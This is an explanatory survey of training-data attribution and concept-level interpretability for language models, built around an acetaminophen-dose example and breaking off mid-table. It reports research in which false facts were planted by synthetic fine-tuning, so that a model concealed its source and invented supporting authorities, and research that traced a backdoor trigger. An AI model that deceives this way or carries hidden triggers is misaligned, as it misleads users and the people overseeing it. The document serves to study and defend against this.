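# Explaining an AI model's beliefs by its training data or by its internal concepts

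## What it means to explain an answer by its data or by its concepts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns facts from very large collections of text, not from entries its developers write by hand, so no one can look up an entry to see why it gave an answer. Researchers have built two families of tools to help explain these answers. Provenance explanations name the data behind an answer, either training examples or documents the model read while answering. Concept-level explanations name what the model represents internally as it answers.

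The two families developed in separate research communities. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these communities share most of their techniques and differ mainly in perspective. Data attribution is used to study the model's training, while component attribution is used to study its internal parts, mostly at the moment of answering. This difference matters a good deal to an overseer, meaning whoever must decide whether to trust or correct a model.

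Suppose someone asks a model how much acetaminophen (called paracetamol outside the United States) an adult may take in a day, and the model answers 4,000 mg. This matches *Acetaminophen*, a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration, which sets 4,000 mg in 24 hours as the maximum for adults and children 12 and over and warns that an overdose can cause liver failure and death. But in 2011 the maker of Tylenol, the best-known American brand, announced that it was cutting the labelled daily maximum for its Extra Strength pills from 4,000 to 3,000 mg (NEJM Clinician, 2011). Tylenol's dosing page, *Dosing for Adults Acetaminophen Products*, still gives 4,000 mg as the level above which severe liver damage may occur. The training data of a model trained on the web very likely includes both numbers, often surrounded by much the same words.

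### Weights, activations and beliefs

A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model receives the opening of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The training loss measures how badly the model did. For one token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss lists how quickly the loss would rise with a slight increase in each weight. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers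 the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

The weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but the activations change from one question to the next. As a prompt passes through the model, each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of them. This list is the activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction **v** is an arrow in that space, and the product **v** · **a** = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … measures how far an activation **a** lies along it. If the activations of true statements tend to lie further along some arrow than those of false ones, that arrow is a candidate for a direction of truth. Influence scores and related methods concern how training produced the weights, whereas concept-level tools read the activations.

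Here, "belief" means information that a model holds and that shapes its answers, with no claim about consciousness. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) used the word in a similar way, while allowing that models may not have beliefs in the sense that people do. *Are language models rational?* (2024) cautions that a person can learn something from a model because the information is somewhere inside it, even if the model's internal state doesn't amount to knowledge or belief.

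Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer correctly. It should be coherent, so that the reading for "the limit is 4,000 mg" stays the same when someone rewords the sentence and reverses when someone negates it. It should be uniform, so that one method of reading it works for both geography and medicine. And the model should use it in producing its output. This last condition is the hardest to establish and the one most often missing from concept-level explanations.

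### What each explanation returns

The table shows invented but typical outputs for the acetaminophen answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations. Sparse features are directions from a large learned dictionary, usually labelled according to the texts that activate them most.

| Explanation | Output for "4,000 mg" | What an overseer may conclude | What remains open |
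|---|---|---|---|
| Influence scores | Ranked training documents, a pharmacy leaflet at the top | By estimate, the leaflet pushed the model towards this answer | Whether the leaflet is right, or merely has similar wording |
| Text matching | Three training pages with the phrase "4,000 mg in 24 hours" | The phrase occurs in the training data | Whether those pages had any effect |
| Retrieval citation | A link to the FDA's page | A reader can check the claim there | Whether the model relied on that page |
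| Probe score | 0.93 on a probe for true statements | The activation resembles those of true statements | Whether the model uses this signal, and whether the claim is true |
| Sparse features | "Drug dosage", "liver damage", "official limits" | These features are active | Which of them, if any, led to the number |

Influence scores, text matches and citations are easy to confuse because they all point the overseer to a document. An influence score estimates how the model's output would change if its developers had trained it without a given example. Even a good estimate can mislead the overseer about why the example matters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that a document may score highly because of some feature that merely accompanies the fact in question. For example, a leaflet about ibuprofen might rank near the top because it has the same phrasing,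 even though it gives a different number. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a search that starts from a single answer favours examples that resemble it in wording over examples that share its meaning.

Text matching doesn't estimate how much the training data affected an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word overlaps between an answer and the complete training data of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system showed training pages with those very words. A reader can open the page and judge it, but the developers say that a match is neither a cause of the output nor supporting evidence for it. Looser kinds of resemblance don't establish cause either. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language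 Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model built to be interpretable. The model can retrieve the training examples closest to an output in its own internal representation, and its developers head their account of this "Similarity not causation".

A retrieval system fetches documents when a user asks a question and places them in the prompt, and the model cites them as it writes. These citations don't trace the answer to the model's training data. The model could cite the FDA's page even if no training document had mentioned acetaminophen. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports an answer and contributive if it is a training source that influenced the model to produce that answer. One document can be both. They note that a source that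 is only corroborative does little to explain why the model gave its answer, so it is little help in correcting a model that is wrong.

Even a document in the prompt may have played no part in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish citation correctness (the source supports the claim) from citation faithfulness (the model relied on the source), and found that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model and tighter controls. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into another of the original passages, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the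 same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Pasting words this way moved the citation in 9 to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets and in about 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. These figures count only citations that four pasted words can move, so they may leave out other citations to passages the model never used.

### Origin, representation and justification

An overseer who asks why the model says 4,000 mg may want to know how the model came to hold this belief, what it represents as it answers, or whether the belief is justified. Influence scores bear on the first question, and probes and sparse features bear on the second. Neither kind of method shows whether the belief is justified, though people often read both as if they did.

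Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* places this within a broader distinction between how new knowledge arises and how people validate it. Philosophers disagree about what justification requires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, some tie it to how likely a belief is to be true, and others to whether a person formed or holds the belief responsibly. An overseer can just ask whether the best available evidence supports the claim, which for the dose means consulting the regulator and the current label. The claim's origin matters somewhat, since a number from a joke forum deserves less trust than one from a pharmacology textbook, but the forum may happen to be right and the textbook may predate a change of label.

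Experiments with planted falsehoods illustrate this separation. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers generate documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, then train a model further on them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 models this way, using 10,000 documents for each false fact. They also trained one model to adopt whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions about false facts absent from its training, this model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag in 86% of responses, compared with 9% for the original model. In one pair of examples, the trained model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated.

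Sutradhar and Roger then used a tool that translates activations from the middle layers into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up. In the original model, these words came up often when the tag held a false fact. In the trained models, they came up no more often than when the models recalled true facts. So the researchers knew where the belief came from and found no internal sign of doubt, yet the claim was false. (They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true, and they accept that behaviour alone cannot prove more.) If somebody planted a wrong dose this way, an accurate influence score and an accurate probe could both fail to reveal the error.

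Concept-level explanations can also mislead, because a concept can be present in the activations without affecting the answer. Madsen and colleagues write that a probe shows that information is decodable, "not that the model uses it". A probe may also detect the wrong concept. Herrmann and Levinstein describe their earlier tests of probes that seemed to detect truth. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general. Intervening on the activations can test whether the model uses a representation. If pushing the activation along the supposed direction of falsehood makes the model give up its answer of 4,000 mg, while an equally large push in a random direction does not, there is reason to think that the model uses the representation.

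### Measures of detection

Overseers often care less about explaining one answer than about detecting deception, memorized text or unsupported claims across thousands of outputs. A detector usually scores each output and flags those above a threshold that the overseer picks. For example, an overseer might have 1,000 answers about drug doses, 100 of which contain a figure that no reliable source supports.

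| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported figure | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported figure | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the detector catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is. If only 100 of 100,000 answers contained an unsupported figure, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would raise about 5,075 flags, of which 80 would be right. Precision would be below 2%, and a human reviewer would soon stop reading the flags.

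AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two unsupported answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and three supported ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the unsupported answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but can make them look better than they would be in use, because it includes thresholds that nobody would choose. A detector with a high AUROC may still miss most cases at the false-positive rate an overseer can tolerate.

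### Tests of an explanation

The most important test of an explanation is whether removing the cause it names changes the answer. To run this test, researchers retrain the model without the training documents, alter the cited source, or edit the concept's activation. Madsen and colleagues express the requirement as |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the actual change in the model's output, Δ̂ is the change the explanation predicts, and ξ is the tolerated error.

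A removal needs a comparison, since removing almost anything may have some effect. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find training sentences that help models learn 15 grammatical phenomena indirectly, then retrained the models without them. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than it did after removing a matched random group. Khan and Bhuyan's experiment also shows why a comparison matters. In one version, they pasted words into a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model then cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79 to 90% of the time, but the rate was 100% without the pasted words, so the high rate is not evidence that those words drew the citations.

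Some otherwise acceptable explanations take too much time or computing to produce. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples with standard influence functions, and 57 seconds with a shortcut that only compares each example's activation with a chosen direction. OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds per answer, but it looks only for identical wording. Scoring that many documents with standard influence functions at the same rate would take more than a century of computing, so researchers usually score a sample. A probe adds very little computation, so it can run while the model is still writing its answer.

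The choice of method often depends on access before speed matters. Influence functions require the weights and the training examples, and text matching requires the whole training collection, which most developers don't release. Probes and sparse features require the activations, so the developer and anyone who can download the weights can use them. A customer who uses the model through a website sees only its text and perhaps its citations. For the acetaminophen answer, that customer can open the FDA's page and check the dose, but can't find out which documents the model learned the number from or what was active inside it when it answered.

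## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training example

An influence function approximates the result of leave-one-out retraining, in which a developer retrains a model without one of its *n* training examples. For the acetaminophen answer, the developer would delete the pharmacy leaflet, retrain the model, and check whether it gives "4,000 mg" a lower probability. Scoring every example this way takes *n* more training runs.

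Influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect without retraining the model, come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel described them in 1974. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to large language models.

### From retraining to a formula

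Sindlinger and colleagues give the derivation step by step. The model's weights are θ, and its loss on an example *z* is L(*z*). The derivation assumes that training has found the weights with the lowest possible average loss over the *n* training examples.

Removing a training example is an all-or-nothing change, but calculus requires a continuous one, so the derivation varies the example's weight instead. Suppose the developer minimizes the average loss plus ε L(*z*), where ε is a small number. Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to −1/*n* exactly cancels the example's share of the average, which is equivalent to removing the example.

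The next step is to find how far the weights move as the dial turns. At a minimum, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Turning the dial adds ε∇L(*z*) to that gradient, where ∇L(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, so the weights have to shift until the gradient is zero again. A small shift Δθ changes the gradient of the average loss by *H*Δθ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The two changes must cancel:

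*H*Δθ + ε∇L(*z*) = 0, so Δθ = −ε *H*⁻¹∇L(*z*)

Setting ε = −1/*n* gives the estimated shift from removing the example, (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇L(*z*). The last step carries this shift to the output. If *q* is the query, meaning the question together with the answer under study, a small shift in the weights changes the loss on *q* by the gradient ∇L(*q*) times the shift. The result is the influence formula:

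change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

A positive value means that removing *z* would make the model worse at producing the answer, so *z* supported it. The training gradient ∇L(*z*) shows which weights the example affects and how strongly, and the query gradient ∇L(*q*) shows which weights the answer depends on. If the two gradients have little in common, the influence is close to zero.

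The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Removing one example moves the weights much less in directions where the average loss curves steeply than in directions where it is nearly flat. This is because moving the weights in a steep direction quickly raises the loss on the other examples. For example, a model might have two weights, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and a query gradient of (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 0.5). The dot product of each example's gradient with the query gradient is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Dividing by the curvature first gives 0.1 for A and 5 for B, which reverses the ranking.

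### A case worked by hand

Estimating an average is a very simple training problem, with θ as the only weight. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9 and the squared loss (θ − *x*)², the average loss is lowest at θ = 5. There, the gradient for the number 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8 and the Hessian is 2. The formula therefore predicts that removing 9 shifts θ by (1/3) × (−8/2) = −1.33, from 5 to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives θ = 3, so the predicted shift is in the right direction but only two thirds of the actual size.

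The estimate falls short because the formula follows a tangent instead of the true curve. For any ε, the best θ is (5 + 9ε)/(1 + ε). The formula uses the tangent to this curve at ε = 0, but removing the number means setting ε to −1/3, which is far from 0. Equivalently, the formula uses the curvature of the loss from all three numbers, although only two remain after the removal.

In general, if *m* is the average of *n* numbers, removing one of them, *x*, shifts the average by (*m* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). The formula gives (*m* − *x*)/*n*, which is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true shift. That is two thirds for three numbers, 99% for a hundred and 99.9% for a thousand.

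Estimating the change in loss from this shift adds another error. If the query is the number 6, its loss rises by 8, from 1 before the removal to 9 after retraining, but the formula predicts a rise of 2.67. With 1,000 copies each of 2, 4 and 9, removing a single 9 raises the loss on 6 by 0.002669, and the formula predicts 0.002667. On a large dataset, the formula can be extremely accurate if the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, but neural networks usually meet neither condition.

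### Simplifying the Hessian

Nobody can compute the formula directly for a language model, because the Hessian *H* is too large. For a model with 100 million weights, which is small by current standards, *H* has 10 quadrillion entries and would take 40 petabytes to store at four bytes an entry. Koh and Liang used iterative methods that approximate the product *H*⁻¹∇L(*z*) without computing *H* in full. Many newer methods replace *H* with something simpler. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) note that many of these methods reduce to a normalized product of the query gradient and the training gradient.

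| Method | What takes the place of the Hessian | Extra passes over the training data to prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing: every direction counts equally | None |
| TrackStar | Averages of products of gradient entries | One |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer | One |
| EK-FAC | The same matrices, with the curvature measured again along their main directions | Two |

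Gradient similarity multiplies the two gradients, as in the direct scores for A and B above. It is based on TracIn, which adds up such products over checkpoints saved during training, weighting each by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). Sindlinger and colleagues use only the final checkpoint, so this method needs by far the least compute of the four.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, estimates curvature from gradient autocorrelations, which are only loosely related to the true Hessian. It multiplies each pair of entries in a gradient and averages the products over many examples, including the queries. Dividing by these averages reduces the weight of directions that are common to most gradients and would otherwise dominate every score.

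K-FAC models the curvature more closely. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and treats each layer of the network separately. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are statistically independent of the gradients passed back from the output, which lets it replace the layer's matrix with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, the original matrix has a trillion entries and the two smaller ones have a million each. EK-FAC corrects part of the error from the independence assumption.

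The gradients are also hard to store, since each contains as many numbers as the model has weights. Sindlinger and colleagues compress them using random matrices of +1s and −1s, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. They also scale every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with unusually large gradients don't top every ranking.

These engineering choices can matter more than refining the Hessian approximation. In a small check with 16 pairs of queries per grammatical phenomenon, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. But when they simplified the query gradients and left the training gradients uncompressed, as Grosse and colleagues did, the correlation with their other rankings was only 0.20 to 0.75.

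### Following the training run

The influence formula uses only the finished weights. Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an example through the training run itself. Let *r* be the sensitivity of the weights to removing *z*, and η the learning rate. In plain gradient descent each training step changes *r* as follows:

new *r* = *r* − η*H*·*r* + η∇L(*z*)

The middle term shrinks the existing shift wherever training on the other data pulls the weights back. The last term adds a new shift only at steps where the model trains on *z*.

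The example with three numbers shows the difference when training starts at θ = 0 and takes three steps with a learning rate of 0.25. With all the data, θ goes to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375. With the weight on the number 9 set to zero, θ goes to 1, 1.67 and 2.11, so the true effect of the removal after three steps is −2.26. Unrolling estimates −1.79, and the influence formula, applied to the unfinished model, estimates −1.54. If training continues, both estimates settle at −1.33.

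In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that this convergence holds much more widely, including when the loss has many minima, which the older derivation did not allow. If the step size shrinks suitably and training settles in a minimum, unrolling approaches the influence formula, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training. However, language model developers often stop training well before a minimum, so the two estimates can still differ in practice.

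Exact unrolling takes a great deal of computing, which researchers have reduced in different ways. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. Each segment then needs only a calculation much like the influence formula, using EK-FAC to estimate the curvature. SOURCE did particularly well on networks that had not converged or had been trained in several stages, as most chatbots are.

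MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, using an algorithm called REPLAY from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY starts from the loss on the query and works backwards through training, adding up each example's contribution at every step. This requires the model's state at each step in reverse order, but storing every state would take too much memory. REPLAY therefore saves some checkpoints and reruns the training steps between them to recover the other states (*GUILD*, 2026).

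Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested their method, MAGIC, by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score, and a perfect score is 1. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, where earlier methods reached 0.25. It scored 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions. On Gemma-2B, the earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, did no better than random guessing.

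MAGIC works only if the result of training changes smoothly with the weighting of the data, which isn't the case for many standard training recipes. Ilyas and Engstrom often found smooth variants of these recipes. One easy fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the analysis from there, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

### The price of accuracy

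In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) described a choice between methods that need little computation but often fail on neural networks and accurate ones that require training thousands of models. MAGIC eases this tradeoff but does not remove it, because each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On the image classifier, a query took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But the running time of those methods hardly grows with more queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion, so its advantage disappears somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

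A developer with 500 suspect answers would thus need as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method intended to reduce this computation. One replay can measure a weighted combination of many queries as easily as a single query, so SPELL picks informative combinations and estimates the separate scores from them. The table gives SPELL's linear datamodeling scores for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed.

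| Replays of training | Image classifier | Language model (92 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods at these budgets, but cutting computation tenfold still lost more than half of the accuracy. Chen and colleagues built a second method, MAGE, to reproduce the full table of influence scores as closely as possible. With 100 replays on the image classifier, MAGE's overall error fell to 16%, but it scored only 0.34 at predicting the results of retraining. The overall error depends mostly on queries with large influence scores, so a method can keep it low by fitting those well, even if it does poorly on the rest.

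In all these language model experiments, the researchers traced only the fine-tuning of an existing model. A model most likely learned the acetaminophen limit during pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training. Tracing that answer with MAGIC would cost several times as much as pretraining the model again, and no overseer will pay that much for one answer.

Methods that follow the training run need less computation but are also inexact. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors by leaving an example out of a single training step, completing the run, and comparing the actual change in loss with the estimate. They found that the main mismatch between the formulas and real training was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but nearly all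 modern language models are trained with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses the squares to scale the step for each weight. Leaving out an example therefore changes the size of later steps as well as the direction of the step it was left out of.

Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared rank correlations with the actual changes.

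| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with the learning rate, because the approximation is less accurate for larger steps, and with the number of training steps still to come, because the errors accumulate. Scores are therefore most reliable for examples the model saw near the end of training and much less reliable for those it saw early in a long run, which may include the leaflet. Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal for this error that developers can compute without retraining. On small image networks, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.83 to 0.89. They tested no model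 larger than Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and their analysis does not cover MAGIC.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original influence formula performs poorly in practice. But Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates are often quite accurate despite the approximations, and that researchers have been checking them against the wrong experiment.

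Bae and colleagues separate the gap between the formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The first arises because a network has many minima. The formula describes a move from the existing weights, whereas retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum. The second comes from a number λ that practitioners add to the curvature so that they can invert the matrix. Adding λ acts as a penalty on moving away from the current weights. In the example of the three numbers, a λ of 2 would halve the predicted shift from 1.33 to 0.67. The third arises because developers often stop training before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the weights for reasons unrelated to the missing example. The last two are the errors from the straight-line approximation and from inverting the matrix approximately. Bae and colleagues found that these two were at least ten times smaller than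 the others for most networks.

They then wrote down the problem that the formula does approximately solve, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It finds the weights θ that minimize

(1/*n*) Σ *D*(new prediction, old prediction) − ε L(*z*) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_old‖²

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data, where *D* measures how far each prediction has moved. The second term rewards a higher loss on the example *z*, and the third penalizes changes to the weights. The solution is a model with similar weights that does worse on *z* but otherwise behaves much as before.

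The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and three kinds of reference result, for networks trained to recognize handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the existing weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
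| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so most of the weak correlations are hard to tell from zero. The agreement in the last column is much clearer, though it is weaker by rank (0.52 for LeNet). They argue that this response is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. Its difference from retraining still matters to an overseer, because a high score for the leaflet suggests that the model could not easily do worse on the leaflet without changing its answer about the dose. The score doesn't establish that a model trained without the leaflet would have given a different dose.

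### Random retraining and groups of examples

Retraining is also an imprecise standard, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Removing one example from a large dataset often has a smaller effect than this random variation. With the 3,000 numbers above, removing one 9 shifts the average by 0.0013. If training added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a developer would need about 450 runs with the 9 and 450 without it for the shift to be twice its standard error.

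Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out tests are "not broken, just noisy". They argue that attribution should predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of models that training might produce. Some examples barely affect the average prediction but strongly affect how much predictions vary between training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average most, while removing a different one changed the distribution most and made the predictions much less certain.

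Ilyas and Engstrom take the opposite approach and hold the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, so their estimate applies to one particular model. This suits an overseer investigating a system already in use, while the distributional approach suits a developer choosing data for the next model. Averaging MAGIC's results over several random seeds estimates the average effect, but takes several times as much computation.

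Removing examples one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If hundreds of web pages give the 4,000 mg limit, deleting all of them could change the answer, but deleting any one will probably change nothing, so each may get a score near zero. Influence methods usually estimate a group's effect by adding up its members' scores, which can be inaccurate even for an average. Removing 4 from the numbers 2, 4 and 9 shifts the average by +0.5, and removing 9 shifts it by −2, for a total of −1.5. Removing both shifts it by −3, while the formula's estimates for the two add up to only −1.

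Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples. MAGIC has the same weakness. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its score on the image classifier fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5%, although it stayed above 0.99 on the fine-tuned language model. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) studies group effects using Bae and colleagues' response function as the reference instead of retraining, so an estimate that is accurate by that standard may not predict what retraining would do.

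### The choice of counterfactual

These disputes are all about which hypothetical change an influence score describes. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone reporting a score should specify the behaviour to explain, the change to the training example, and the training process that follows the change. Two methods that differ on any of these may rank examples differently even if both are exactly right.

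To separate such differences from approximation error, Li and colleagues used a simple image classifier whose loss has a single minimum, for which they could compute the effects accurately. The table shows how often two rankings put a pair of training examples in the same order, which would be 50% by chance. These percentages are calculated from the rank correlations that Li and colleagues report.

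| What differs | Rankings compared | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss on the query, or raw score of the correct answer | 70% |
| Change to the example | Removing it, or giving it very slightly more weight | 99% |
| Change to the example | Removing it, or giving it much more weight | 89% |
| Training process | One training step, or five | 98% |
| Training process | One training step, or the inverse-Hessian estimate of full re-optimization | 52% |

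The last row is relevant to the shortcuts for the Hessian. It shows almost no relationship between gradient similarity, which approximates the effect of one extra training step on an example, and the full influence formula, which approximates the effect of training to a new minimum. Gradient similarity is therefore not just a rougher version of the same estimate, and it may be more useful for some purposes.

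The choice of behaviour also matters in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, on 5,000 science questions with explanations. They gave 500 of the training examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question, then tested whether influence methods could find each kind. They measured precision averaged over thresholds, on which guessing scores about 0.10. For the wrong answers, methods scored 0.64 to 0.94 when they used each example's effect on the answer token, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they used the loss on the explanation. The reverse held for the mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.60 with the loss on the explanation and 0.24 with the margin between the specified answer and its strongest rival.

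Another experiment used a model with a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it give wrong answers when certain phrases appeared together. TracIn found the responsible examples with an average precision of 0.87 when it used the score of the answer token, and 0.48 when it used the loss on the whole response. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by the answer-token version and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%.

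A common default is to measure influence on the loss for the whole response, which for the acetaminophen answer would mix the dose with grammar and phrasing. An overseer who wants to know why the model gave 4,000 mg and not 3,000 mg could instead measure influence on the difference between the model's scores for those two numbers. Kowal and colleagues replace the output in the formula with a concept inside the model. Li and colleagues found no measure that was best in every case. When they searched for mislabelled images, switching from the loss to the raw score of the correct class raised TracIn's average precision from 0.35 to 0.60 but lowered that of an inverse-Hessian method from 0.54 to 0.42.

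## Whether influential examples are the ones that taught the answer

Someone who asks where the 4,000 mg answer came from usually hopes to find the text the model learned it from near the top of an influence ranking. Earlier studies of large language models mostly assumed that such text would be there. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this assumption by building a setting in which they knew which training sentences contained the information to be learned.

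### A test with known sources

In their test, the researchers first pick something a model can learn, such as a rule of grammar or a fact, and separate the training sentences that show it from the rest. They then train a full model on all the sentences and a filtered model on only the rest. They keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, because the missing sentences seem to have made the difference there. Finally, they rank the full model's training sentences by their influence on its answer to each question and calculate the precision in the top ten, which is the share of those ten sentences that show the rule or fact.

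The models use the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers trained the smaller one, which has 125 million weights, on 68 million to 1.3 billion tokens, and the larger one, which has 356 million, on 5.6 billion. The training data came from Common Corpus, a collection of text that is in the public domain or permissively licensed. For facts, the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia.

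Each grammar question is a pair of sentences, one of which breaks a rule. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the precision in the top ten for each way of approximating the Hessian.

| Rule | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full and filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
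|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words that need a negation or similar context | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
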